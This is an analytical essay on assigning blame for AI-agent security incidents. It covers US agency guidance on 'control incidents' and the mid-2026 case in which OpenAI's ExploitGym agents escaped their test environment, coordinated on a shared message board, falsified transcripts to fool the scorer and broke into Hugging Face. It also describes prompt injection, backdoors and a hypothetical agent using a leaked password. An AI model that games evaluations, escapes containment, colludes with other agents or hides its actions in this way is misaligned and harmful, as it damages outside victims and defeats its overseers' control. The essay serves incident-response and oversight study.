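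The guide's behavior section opens with a worked example in which a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The insider is using the agent as a tool, but investigators could easily misread the incident because the records would show the agent deleting the logs.

The agencies use the term "confused deputy" for the general pattern, in which someone with few permissions gets an agent with many permissions to act for them. In another of their examples, an attacker uses a procurement agent's access to change contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made every change. An official who read only the logs might conclude the agent had acted alone. Before recording an AI as the culprit, the official would also need to know what requests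 the agent received and who sent them.

Some of the guide's terms could mislead her as well. Its heading "Rogue agents" covers agents that an attacker has compromised, for instance by stealing their credentials or tampering with their software. In ordinary speech, a rogue agent has slipped its owner's control without anybody's help. The guide's "Privilege compromise" doesn't require an attacker, since it also covers an agent that has more access than its job requires because somebody set it up badly. A count of "rogue agent" incidents in the guide's sense would include only hijacked agents and leave out the Texas one.

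### A deployment risk, and almost a source

Another of the agencies' five groups covers accountability, which comes close to the problem of attribution. Several agents may each make part of a decision, so it can be hard to tell which agent or design choice caused an error. The logs can be huge and repetitive. The same prompt can also produce different actions at different times. An investigator in the Texas case couldn't settle the matter by repeating the request, because the agent might price the pump correctly the second time.

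Several of their recommendations would produce better evidence. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, a key or certificate that other systems can verify, so that its actions don't look like an employee's. Developers should log agents' tool use in a form people can read. Operators should keep agents from altering the logs and define in advance who is legally accountable for what an agent does. If the Texas firm had done all this, it could show what its agent did and what the employee had asked for.

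The guide passes the first of the three tests for an AI culprit because it covers harm that no attacker caused. It partly passes the second because it lists goal misalignment and deception, which are causes within the AI itself. But the agencies present these as risks for an organization to consider before it deploys an agent, and most of their examples concern damage to that organization. They give officials no category to record after a break-in, and they write for the firm in Texas more than for the utility in Ohio.

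On the third test, the guide offers a partial procedure. It recommends automatically limiting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly, and having a way to return it to an earlier, known-good state. An operator could use both measures on an agent that nobody had hijacked. But the agencies advise organizations to develop and test incident response procedures for "agent compromise", which security teams normally take to mean that an outsider has taken control. The containment advice does not assign attribution to any office.

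The agencies also recommend handling AI security within existing cybersecurity frameworks, advice that CISA repeated when it announced the guide. This makes sense for defense, since a leaked password is the same problem whoever finds it. But officials recording a culprit would still be using severity scales, attack vectors and threat sources that have no entry for an AI. The agencies acknowledge that governance mechanisms designed for human actors "do not always translate effectively to autonomous AI agents".

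An official could still use the guide informally. If she reported the Texas break-in under the attack vector "other", she could write "goal misalignment, no human direction found" in the description and note that CISA and the NSA both recognize goal misalignment as a risk. NIST's nearest heading, a structural failure of software, would be a worse description of an agent that had also hidden its actions.

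## The October 2026 guidance on agents that act without instruction

On 16 October 2026, five months after the guide to AI agents, NIST, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which defines an "SI control incident" in terms that fit the Texas agent. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents. The NIST contributors work at its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests advanced models, and the NSA contributors work at its Super Intelligence Security Center (SISC).

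National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the document as the government's first effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of AI agents, but the May guide had already done that. The new part seems to be a federal category for incidents that an AI caused without anyone directing it.

### From the Action Plan to the guidance

The project began with the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. Raunak and Cihon (2026), both of NIST, reproduced its item on incident response in a set of slides. Under that item, the government was to add AI to existing incident response doctrine for public bodies and companies, so that "if systems fail" they would do little damage to critical services. NIST was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards, response frameworks and equipment such as "fly-away kits", portable gear that responders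 take to a victim's site. The item was broader than CISA's playbook from six months earlier, which dealt mainly with attacks on AI, because an AI system can fail without an attacker.

NIST held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants. The workshop report came out on 2 November and covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions", according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026), one of the speakers, pointed out that AI can also be used to deceive, either by an attacker who wants better phishing messages or by a defender who runs a decoy system.

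The panelists NIST announced for the workshop included one from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that Anthropic, Google and Meta also said over the summer that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations. These incidents probably explain why the October guidance focuses on training and testing, a much narrower subject than the workshop's.

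Some of the companies that the agencies hope will follow the practices probably helped shape them. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that members of Task Group 8, part of a NIST consortium, gave feedback. The group deals with agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment, and NIST wanted it to bring together organizations that develop and test such agents.

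### What counts as a control incident

In a control incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that "compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed those measures "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight". An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it.

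The agencies give no threshold for "significant". They advise each company to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they list severity scoring as an area for future work. In a press release four days later, the NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". Under the full definition, an incident "may or may not affect an external party", so an agent that switched off its own monitoring on an isolated test server would count, though it might not under the press release's description.

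The condition about the operator concerns the action, not the goal. So if an employee types "get me this data, whatever it takes" and the agent breaks into a system, the break-in was probably uninstructed. A lawyer could still argue that "whatever it takes" covered it.

The last condition concerns the operator's rules, not the victim's. The Texas agent got past the Ohio utility's login, but the Texas firm didn't impose that control. To call the break-in a control incident, an official has to find a rule of the firm's that the agent broke, and the firm apparently set no limits on where the agent could look. "Implicit" policies solve most of this problem, since nearly any employer would say that an assignment to estimate costs doesn't permit using other people's passwords. But a company will recognize a control incident more easily if it has written down clear limits.

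Under the definition, an official has to decide only whether anybody told the agent to do what it did, not whether a language model can have intentions.

| Event | Control incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Texas agent logs in with a leaked password to finish a cost estimate | Probably | Nobody directed the login, and it broke an implicit rule |
| The same agent follows instructions that a foreign service hid on a web page | No | An adversary directed it |
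| A gang gives its agents a list of hospitals to break into | No | The operator directed the break-ins |
| A security tester's agents go beyond the hospital they may test and enter its supplier | Yes, if the tester limited them to the hospital | The agents broke the limits of the task |
| The Bureau of Reclamation's maintenance agent searches personnel files | Yes, if the search was significant | The agent went beyond its task, though it had legitimate access |

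The agencies compare their definition of a control incident with the statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident. A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas a control incident originates with an AI system. One break-in can be both, a cybersecurity incident for the Ohio utility and a control incident for the Texas firm. Each company holds records that the other lacks.

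A control incident can occur without a break-in. The agencies' examples include agents that operate machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authorization. According to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police. If nobody directed the model to send it, the tip would fit the definition even if no computer was compromised.

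The agencies also define a "near-miss", an occurrence that didn't become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. If the Texas agent had opened the file with the password and noted a plan to log in, but the employee had happened to cancel the job, the firm would have had a near-miss with no victim to report it.

*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) calls agents that act without instruction "rogue", a word the May guide uses only for hijacked agents.

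### Cause before category

The agencies do not treat the actions of two kinds of hijacked AI as the main cause of a control incident, because they consider those actions "instructed". The first is an agent subjected to prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the agent processes, such as a web page. The second is a backdoored model, which somebody has deliberately trained to misbehave when it receives a secret signal.

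Attribution normally comes at the end of an investigation, but here it determines whether an event counts as a control incident. An official can rate an intrusion on the severity schema, and CISA can score one, without knowing who did it. But nobody can be sure that an event is a control incident until investigators have established that no person directed the agent.

In the Texas case, the firm would first have to rule out its own employee, which is fairly easy if it kept his instructions. It would then have to rule out an outsider by checking everything the agent read before it logged in, including the obscure page about pumps. A backdoor is harder to rule out because the trigger could be an ordinary-looking phrase, and the firm didn't train the model, so it would need the developer's help. Even the developer might not find a backdoor that a skilled adversary had hidden well.

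Mixed cases are harder still. Suppose the text on the web page told the agent only to copy the drawings, but the agent then deleted the utility's logs to avoid setting off an alarm. An adversary directed the copying, but perhaps nobody directed the deletion. The agencies say only that a prompt injection wouldn't be the *primary* cause of a control incident, so an official could reasonably record the deletion separately.

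The exclusion also gives companies a reason to look for an outside attacker. A firm that wanted to be seen as a victim, rather than as the owner of an agent that acted without instruction, could cite a suspicious sentence on a page the agent had opened as evidence of an attack.

The agencies had a good reason to exclude hijacked agents from their definition of a control incident, because the FBI can look for the person behind a hijacking. The NSA's press release obscures this exclusion, because an agent that obeys hidden instructions is also acting outside its user's intent. A security team that relied on the release alone would record the hijacked Texas agent as a control incident, contrary to the full definition.

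In the first hours, no one knows whether the agent acted without instruction or followed somebody's orders. That is a serious objection to using the definition as a test for whether to act. The company can still respond, because the recommended triggers for a shutdown include unintended activity, failed controls and tampering with monitors, all of which an operator can observe without knowing the cause. The uncertainty does affect what the company can truthfully report, and "possible control incident, cause not established" would be accurate on the first day.

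### Five phases and ten practices

The agencies group the practices by phase, in an order that security teams already use for ordinary incidents.

| Phase | Practice | Examples of what a company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Limit each agent's access; allow it to reach only listed network addresses; state the bounds of its task |
| Prepare | 2. Organizational readiness | Run drills; set severity scores; open a channel for reports from outsiders; use external auditors |
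| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network |
| Detect | 4. Reliable monitors | Attack the monitors in tests; keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserve the model, its surroundings and its records |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected agents, pause similar ones and cancel stolen credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Rebuild from trusted copies; replay the incident to check that the new controls catch it |
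| Report | 8. Affected parties | Tell the owners of systems that the agent entered |
| Report | 9. Government | Make legally required reports, then voluntary ones |
| Report | 10. The public | Share details where appropriate |

Some of the preparation also produces evidence. If the Texas firm had told its agent to use only public price lists and the firm's own files, the instruction might have prevented the break-in. Even if the break-in had still happened, the firm could have shown investigators a written limit that the agent ignored. Running each job on separate infrastructure would also help, because fewer other programs could have left the traces.

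The agencies tell companies to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". After October 2026, a company that gave an agent unrestricted internet access therefore can't easily defend itself by claiming that nobody could have foreseen a break-in.

Recovery is more complicated when the incident happened while the model was still in training, because a careless correction could teach it to hide misconduct. For example, a model penalized only when a monitor catches it breaking in might learn to avoid the monitor. National Law Review reports that the agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", in which the company avoids reinforcing the behavior or making later misconduct harder to detect. An agent that had learned to hide its steps would also be harder to identify as the culprit in a later incident.

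### What the company should preserve

The evidence practice covers far more than the log files a victim would keep. As National Law Review lists them, companies should preserve:

- the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves
- intermediate checkpoints, the copies saved at earlier stages of training
- the environment in which the agent was working
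- logs from the network and from the sandbox, the isolated space in which the company tests an agent
- actions and tool calls that the system rejected

Saved weights, earlier checkpoints, network logs and records of rejected actions can each help with attribution. A company may keep training a model after an incident, so the version that broke in could be gone within days unless somebody saves its weights. Earlier checkpoints could show whether the behavior appeared gradually, and perhaps whether somebody introduced it. Network logs show what the agent read, including any hidden instructions. Rejected actions show what the agent tried and failed to do. If the Texas agent had been refused at two other utilities before it got into the Ohio one, the firm's records would reveal both attempts, which those two utilities might not have noticed.

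The agencies also want time-stamped logs that reveal any tampering and are complete enough to reconstruct the agent's path, tool use and reasoning traces (the notes a model writes while working toward an answer). They say companies should check whether similar agents were involved or had the same failure of controls.

Repeating the task is a poor substitute for these records, since the agent may act differently the second time. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in the May workshop wanted more "reasoning-layer telemetry", meaning records of the agent's decision process, because ordinary network monitoring can miss a prompt injection.

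Under the guidance, companies should keep the weights, environments and other items "to the extent necessary to investigate the incident", which leaves each company to judge how much to keep. A company must also notice the incident before its logs expire. TechRadar reports that Anthropic's fabricated police tip went undetected for 72 days, by which time a company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had none left from the incident.

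### Which government body hears about it, and when

Reporting should continue throughout the response, and the company should directly notify everyone whose systems the agent entered, including third parties it only passed through on the way to its final target. The company should also share timelines and transcripts with their responders. This would be a great improvement for the Ohio utility, because its responders would learn from the transcript in an afternoon what the FBI might need months to piece together from server records.

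The company should then meet its legal duties, including any to report a cybersecurity incident to CISA and law enforcement. After that, the agencies ask it to voluntarily share further information about control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and SISC. These reports should focus on the unsanctioned actions and the explanation for them, not only on which systems the agent compromised. Of all the federal reporting channels, this one comes closest to having a place for a finding that an AI caused an incident without being told to.

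The legal duties may be small. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*, CISA sent its final rule under CIRCIA, the 2022 reporting law, to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still pending on 11 November. If the rule takes effect, it would bind the Ohio utility but not the Texas firm. At least in the published summaries, the Key Practices set no deadline in hours for the voluntary reports. They advise sharing details with the public "as early as feasible", where appropriate. TechRadar's examples suggest that this can take months without enforcement. Google, for instance, took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model.

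The government could therefore receive two different reports of the Ohio break-in. The utility might use the reporting form that CISA updated on 9 November, which includes questions on malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats, and uses MITRE's catalogue of attack methods. MeriTalk's account of the form mentions no question about an AI acting alone. The Texas firm might send CAISSI an explanation of why its agent logged in. Unless somebody matched the two reports, the intrusion would remain unsolved at CISA even though CAISSI had the explanation.

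The FBI's role is also unclear. PPD-41 makes it the lead for attribution in significant incidents, but the guidance names a standards body and a center at an intelligence agency as recipients of the most useful explanation, and neither conducts criminal investigations. An FBI agent might receive a report as part of "law enforcement", but would have to ask for the rest.

### Who checks the company's answer

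Nobody outside the company has to confirm the cause. The agencies do recommend that people verify the key facts in the company's first explanation, and that models from outside the family of the model under investigation cross-check them. A model from the same family might share its blind spots. But the company chooses the people and the models, and an incomplete log will mislead a second model as much as the first.

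The insistence on human verification matters. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models in testing. There is too much data for people to read, but they can check the few facts on which an attribution depends, such as the instruction that started the job and the page the agent opened just before it strayed.

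External auditors appear mostly in the preparation phase of the practices. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes their job as assessing controls, monitoring and procedures for detecting incidents. Those assessments don't establish who caused a particular incident. National Law Review calls independent forensic auditing "advisable", but that seems to be the lawyers' own advice rather than a summary of the agencies'.

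Companies can hire outsiders to investigate. According to Johnson, critics complain that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known nonprofits and research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established incident response firms. Incident response firms know how to follow an intruder through a network, while METR knows how language models behave, and an investigator needs both skills to tell a stray agent from a hijacked one.

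### The victims' complaint

The practices are voluntary, and National Law Review notes that the agencies say they do not intend to give legal or compliance advice. The lawyers still expect courts, insurers and business partners to treat the practices as a benchmark of reasonable conduct. That would give companies a reason to keep better evidence, although the prospect of a lawsuit might also make them more cautious about what they write down.

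The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. CISA describes it more narrowly, emphasizing "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", as quoted in The Vanguard USA. The Texas firm only uses an agent, so a single sentence covers it: the practices "may also apply to deployers". The NSA, however, encourages every organization that uses AI to adopt the practices.

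The Mitiga executive who wrote for TechRadar objects that all of this leaves out the victims. He counts roughly 30 disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October of agents that took unauthorized actions in training or testing, and he tallies more than 80 incidents. About half reached an outside party that was not training or testing an agent at the time. He also criticizes the exclusion of prompt injections and the lack of attention to the accounts and access tokens that deployed agents use.

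Mitiga is a security company, so it benefits if potential victims feel unprotected. The agencies' stated purpose is to "help the frontier SI industry prevent, prepare for, and respond rapidly to incidents", so the guidance naturally contains little for anyone other than the companies that run the agents. The agencies do ask those companies to notify victims and to open a channel for their reports. Hijacked agents, which the definition excludes, already appear in CISA's playbook and the May guide.

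The complaint is stronger on evidence. Mitiga's executive advises companies to keep their own records of what agents do on their systems, out of the agents' reach, and to treat an agent's account of itself as "just a claim, not evidence". If the Texas firm lost or edited its logs, the Ohio utility's records would be the only independent check on the firm's account. They could show that the agent had returned three times when the firm admitted to one visit, but not who gave the order.

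The Key Practices are the first of these federal documents both to cover incidents with no human attacker and to name an AI as the source. They also set out a procedure, but the company that ran the agent carries out nearly all of it, including deciding who was responsible. Federal investigators could use the definition in the Key Practices, but no agency has told them to.

NIST may extend the idea beyond AI developers. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency plans to update SP 800-61, its general guide for incident response teams in every kind of organization. It is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The Ohio utility's security staff would be far more likely to consult that guide than one written for AI laboratories. Part B is only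 a possibility, and as proposed it would group misuse by a person with unintended actions an AI takes on its own.

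## Hugging Face, July 2026: who worked out that AI agents did it

Under the October guidance, the company that ran an agent decides what caused an incident. OpenAI had already done this in July 2026, after its agents broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Nine days passed between the start of the intrusion and the first evidence of whose agents they were. Each company held half of that evidence, and for most of that time neither knew the other was investigating the same events.

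### A type of attacker, but no name

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent must find and exploit flaws in software, to measure how well its models could hack. It ran the test in an environment without direct internet access, but the agents got out through flaws in an internal software server. They then used leaked credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to reach some of the company's private data and code. They were inside those systems from 11 to 13 July.

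Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without learning who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an "autonomous AI agent system" had driven the attack from end to end. The company based this on the intruder's behavior, logged as more than 17,000 events across a swarm of temporary machines that received commands through public websites. The attack's speed also suggested an AI. According to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), the models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks.

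Hugging Face first gave the log to commercial AI models, but their safety filters rejected it because they couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone planning one. The company then ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days.

This attribution was good as far as it went, but it described a type of culprit without naming one. Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model the agents used, and suggested either a commercial model that somebody had tricked into ignoring its rules or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Both explanations assume that a person wanted the break-in, and the disclosure refers throughout to an "attacker" and an "adversary". Hugging Face correctly concluded that an AI did the work, but seems to have assumed that the AI was somebody's tool.

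Anyone in Hugging Face's position would probably have assumed the same. The previous year's GTG-1002 campaign, which a foreign state had apparently directed, would have looked much like this one to its victims. The log recorded what the agents did on Hugging Face's computers, but their instructions were on OpenAI's computers.

### Two investigations meet

On 17 July OpenAI, the company responsible for the agents, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI apparently believed at that point that it might be a victim.

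Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the internal server that the agents had used to escape. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and began shutting the test down. OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August that it still saw no connection to Hugging Face at that point. The agents that set off the alarm were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. The company describes this activity as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face, but it helped OpenAI find the agents responsible, which had acted a week earlier.

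The connection came on 20 July. Responders were going through files that the agents had stored in an outsider's account on another company's service, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. When they contacted Hugging Face, three details matched:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, because its own investigators knew that the intruder had taken them.
- The outside storage account had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation too.
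- So had the address of OpenAI's internal server.

OpenAI's address in the victim's records would have proved little alone, because the victim could reasonably have concluded that somebody had hacked OpenAI as well. OpenAI could rule that out because it knew what was running on the server. The stolen credentials were better evidence, since each company had identified them separately.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly attributed the incident to a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. It said all the evidence suggested that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. OpenAI thus identified the agents that carried out the intrusion and said, in effect, that nobody had ordered it.

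The second claim rested entirely on OpenAI's records, but Hugging Face accepted it. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Record also noted that the two companies described materially different ways into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's August report includes both, so the accounts had converged by then.

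The companies and the press disagreed about who discovered the agents' role. OpenAI's announcement credited its own security team with finding the activity. A Reuters report, carried in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, cites two people familiar with the matter who say OpenAI realized its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said Reuters' reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but declined to specify them. The August report partly supports both accounts, since OpenAI's alarm went off without outside help, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's findings to learn what its agents had done outside the company.

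OpenAI had earlier warnings. On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning its internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of the internal server. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the cyber tests two days later. It now says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

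### What the agents' own records added

The July announcement named a culprit and gave a short explanation. On 26 August OpenAI published its full report, and outsiders published theirs. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged.

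The investigators had the intruders' thoughts and messages, which is very rare in a break-in. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had found a way to leave messages on the internal server, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the ExploitGym tasks had no solution, and the agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed.

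The transcripts also changed the accepted account of the motive. A speaker in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had said the agent planned to break in and "steal the answer key", and OpenAI's announcement likewise said that the models were after test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible. Hugging Face's log could not have shown this motive, because an agent looking for answers might open the same files as one looking for clues about the scorer.

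Wijk and colleagues report that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their tasks, but joined in because they expected it to help the group. This is the most important finding for attribution because it is strong evidence that their instructions did not call for the attack. OpenAI's report also gives a plausible cause. Some of the company's training had rewarded models for getting around obstacles by unintended means, and this behavior became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that drove the attack.

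Some agents did give orders. One sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active, and recipients often passed work further down. Another became an important coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. In a criminal gang with this structure, an investigator would separate the people who planned the job from those who did it. Here both groups were copies of software that one company ran for one test, so calling the coordinator a "director" would be accurate in a sense but wouldn't help anyone decide whom to hold responsible.

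The evidence has weaknesses, some of them serious.

In at least 96 transcripts, or roughly 7 percent, an agent had falsified its own record of a command or its result, typically by running one command while the transcript showed another. Wijk and colleagues found that these cases were small tests meant to deceive the automatic scorer rather than a human reader, but they could not rule out better-hidden cases.

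OpenAI also chose the dates to examine, 26 June to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's internal investigation or confirm the claims in its report. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication. The researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to process the large volume of text. The October guidance later advised cross-checking with a model from a different family.

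Wijk and colleagues disclose most of this. They say that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected their judgment while drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

Despite these limits, the finding that nobody ordered the break-in seems sound. Forging more than a thousand long transcripts in which agents discuss cheating on a test would be very difficult. OpenAI also had good reason to prefer another culprit, because an outside attacker would have made it a victim, and the published account is that it lost control of its own agents.

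### Incidents that outsiders found

Victims and outsiders found other incidents, sometimes before OpenAI did. On 28 July the chief technology officer of Modal, a cloud computing company, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had hacked one of its customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The same day OpenAI added to its announcement that agents had used accounts on four outside services, which it did not name, during the Hugging Face incident.

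In September an independent researcher in Germany, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face in the spring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, another Reuters report, describes his evidence. Starting on 13 May, agents used two hijacked Hugging Face accounts to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers, apparently to see how they would respond. The researchers who reviewed the evidence found no sign that the agents got in.

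Two of them supported the attribution by comparing the activity with the agents' known behavior. Tom Hegel, of the security company SentinelOne, said that it matched "to a tee", and Sydney Von Arx, of an AI safety group called the Nightingale Collective, agreed. Security companies recognize state-backed groups in much the same way, from habits that recur across intrusions. The method worked here because OpenAI and Hugging Face had already published so much about the July attack. It is weaker at showing whether someone directed the agents, since directed agents can leave the same traces as undirected ones.

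OpenAI had already disclosed part of this in its August report, where it said an agent had used someone's exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May to look for a protein database file it needed for a training task. Researchers told Reuters the probing appeared to go beyond that description. An OpenAI spokesman said the company had disclosed the 13 May event and had privately notified Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller had flagged.

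The activity on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, is a clearer case of OpenAI learning from others. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff realized their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective had found the activity. Outside researchers also linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI acknowledged some of these incidents only after others had reported them publicly, but it isn't clear whether the wiki incident was one of them.

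A company can have the records it needs and still not know what its agents have done. CTech reported that, according to people familiar with OpenAI's testing, the company often runs several tests at once, each producing so much data that staff can't watch them all in real time. A victim has far less data but knows that something is wrong with its own computers. An official who waits for the company to come forward will miss some incidents, and the person who spots them may be a volunteer with no power to demand the company's logs.

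### What the government did

Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before disclosing it publicly. By the time OpenAI got in touch about its agents, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters couldn't establish whether it had opened a formal investigation. Hugging Face's report is the only part of the threat response on the public record.

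There is even less evidence that other parts of the federal system were involved. Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's account of its response mention no help from CISA, no Cyber UCG and no federal finding about the culprit. Hugging Face says it worked with outside forensic specialists. OpenAI names the security company CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research and the maker of the faulty server software, but no US agency. The FBI rarely discusses open cases, so it may have done work that neither company mentions. But the public attribution came from the two companies, with support from researchers to whom OpenAI had given access.

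PPD-41 didn't clearly require more. OpenAI called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident", but significance under the directive depends on harm, not novelty, and Hugging Face found that the intruder had not altered its public models or published software. An official could have argued that the break-in was significant because it damaged public confidence. Without a judgment that an incident is significant, the directive provides for no lead agency or UCG.

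After OpenAI came forward, The Record noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to the FBI. The bureau could continue either way, because a prosecution doesn't depend on the victim's wishes. But the main offenses in the federal hacking law require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally, so carelessness in running a test fits that law poorly. Hugging Face's chief executive had also said that he saw no malice.

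In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is examining safety across the AI industry. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the probe covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the incident can't have prompted it.

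Both inquiries examine the conduct of a known company, so neither is an attribution in the FBI's sense. That approach is reasonable when the company has already admitted that the agents were its own. It would be less useful after a similar break-in that no company had admitted to, because someone would first have to trace the intruder through the victim's network to find the company, and neither a senator nor the FTC has that job.

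### The AI or the company

Two commentators drew opposite conclusions about the culprit. Hannes Cools, a media scholar, holds that people switched off the safeguards and that blaming the AI excuses the company. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher on AI and security, calls the attack almost entirely self-directed. On the three levels of attribution, the two views come out roughly like this:

| Level | If Cools is right | If Shea-Blymyer is right |
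|---|---|---|
| Machine | OpenAI's test servers | OpenAI's test servers |
| Operator | OpenAI, through software whose safeguards its staff had removed | The agents |
| Director | OpenAI, as the party deemed responsible | Nobody, or almost nobody |

The facts give Cools a good deal of support. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products, and it used models that were less likely to refuse. When it later gave models the instructions and surrounding software from ChatGPT, their tendency to attack infrastructure during the same test fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. Staff also had warnings, several of which the company missed or failed to act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

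OpenAI switched off only some of the safeguards. It removed the filters because it wanted to know the most its models could do, and a model that refuses to hack can't show that. It left the barrier between the agents and the internet in place, but the agents broke through it.

Shea-Blymyer's reading fits the transcripts better. No person picked Hugging Face as a target, told the agents to work together or assigned them parts of the attack. The "almost" in his description is still warranted, because people chose the test, included impossible tasks in it and let the agents keep trying for a very long time. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board.

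Hugging Face's technical staff put little blame on the intruder, though their remarks don't settle who should be held responsible. In a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company calls the intrusion, "from the agent’s point of view, an attempt to cheat the evaluation". Adrien Carreira, who helped write that account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things".

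The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Shea-Blymyer is describing who chose to break in, while Cools is worried about who will be held to account. OpenAI can be answerable for an attack that the agents chose, just as a dog's owner can be liable for a bite he didn't order. An official could record both the agents' choice and the company's responsibility by listing the agents as the operator and OpenAI as responsible for failing to control them, and noting that nobody ordered the attack. The October definition of a control incident would allow this, since turning off a filter isn't the same as telling an agent to attack.

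Cools's objection is strongest against a form that allows only one culprit. If the entry is "AI agent", the case may look closed, with nobody obliged to repair anything or pay for the damage. But entering only "OpenAI" would mislead in the same way as naming the Texas firm, because a reader might conclude that OpenAI meant to steal from Hugging Face.

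## Agents inside government systems: Services Australia and US agencies

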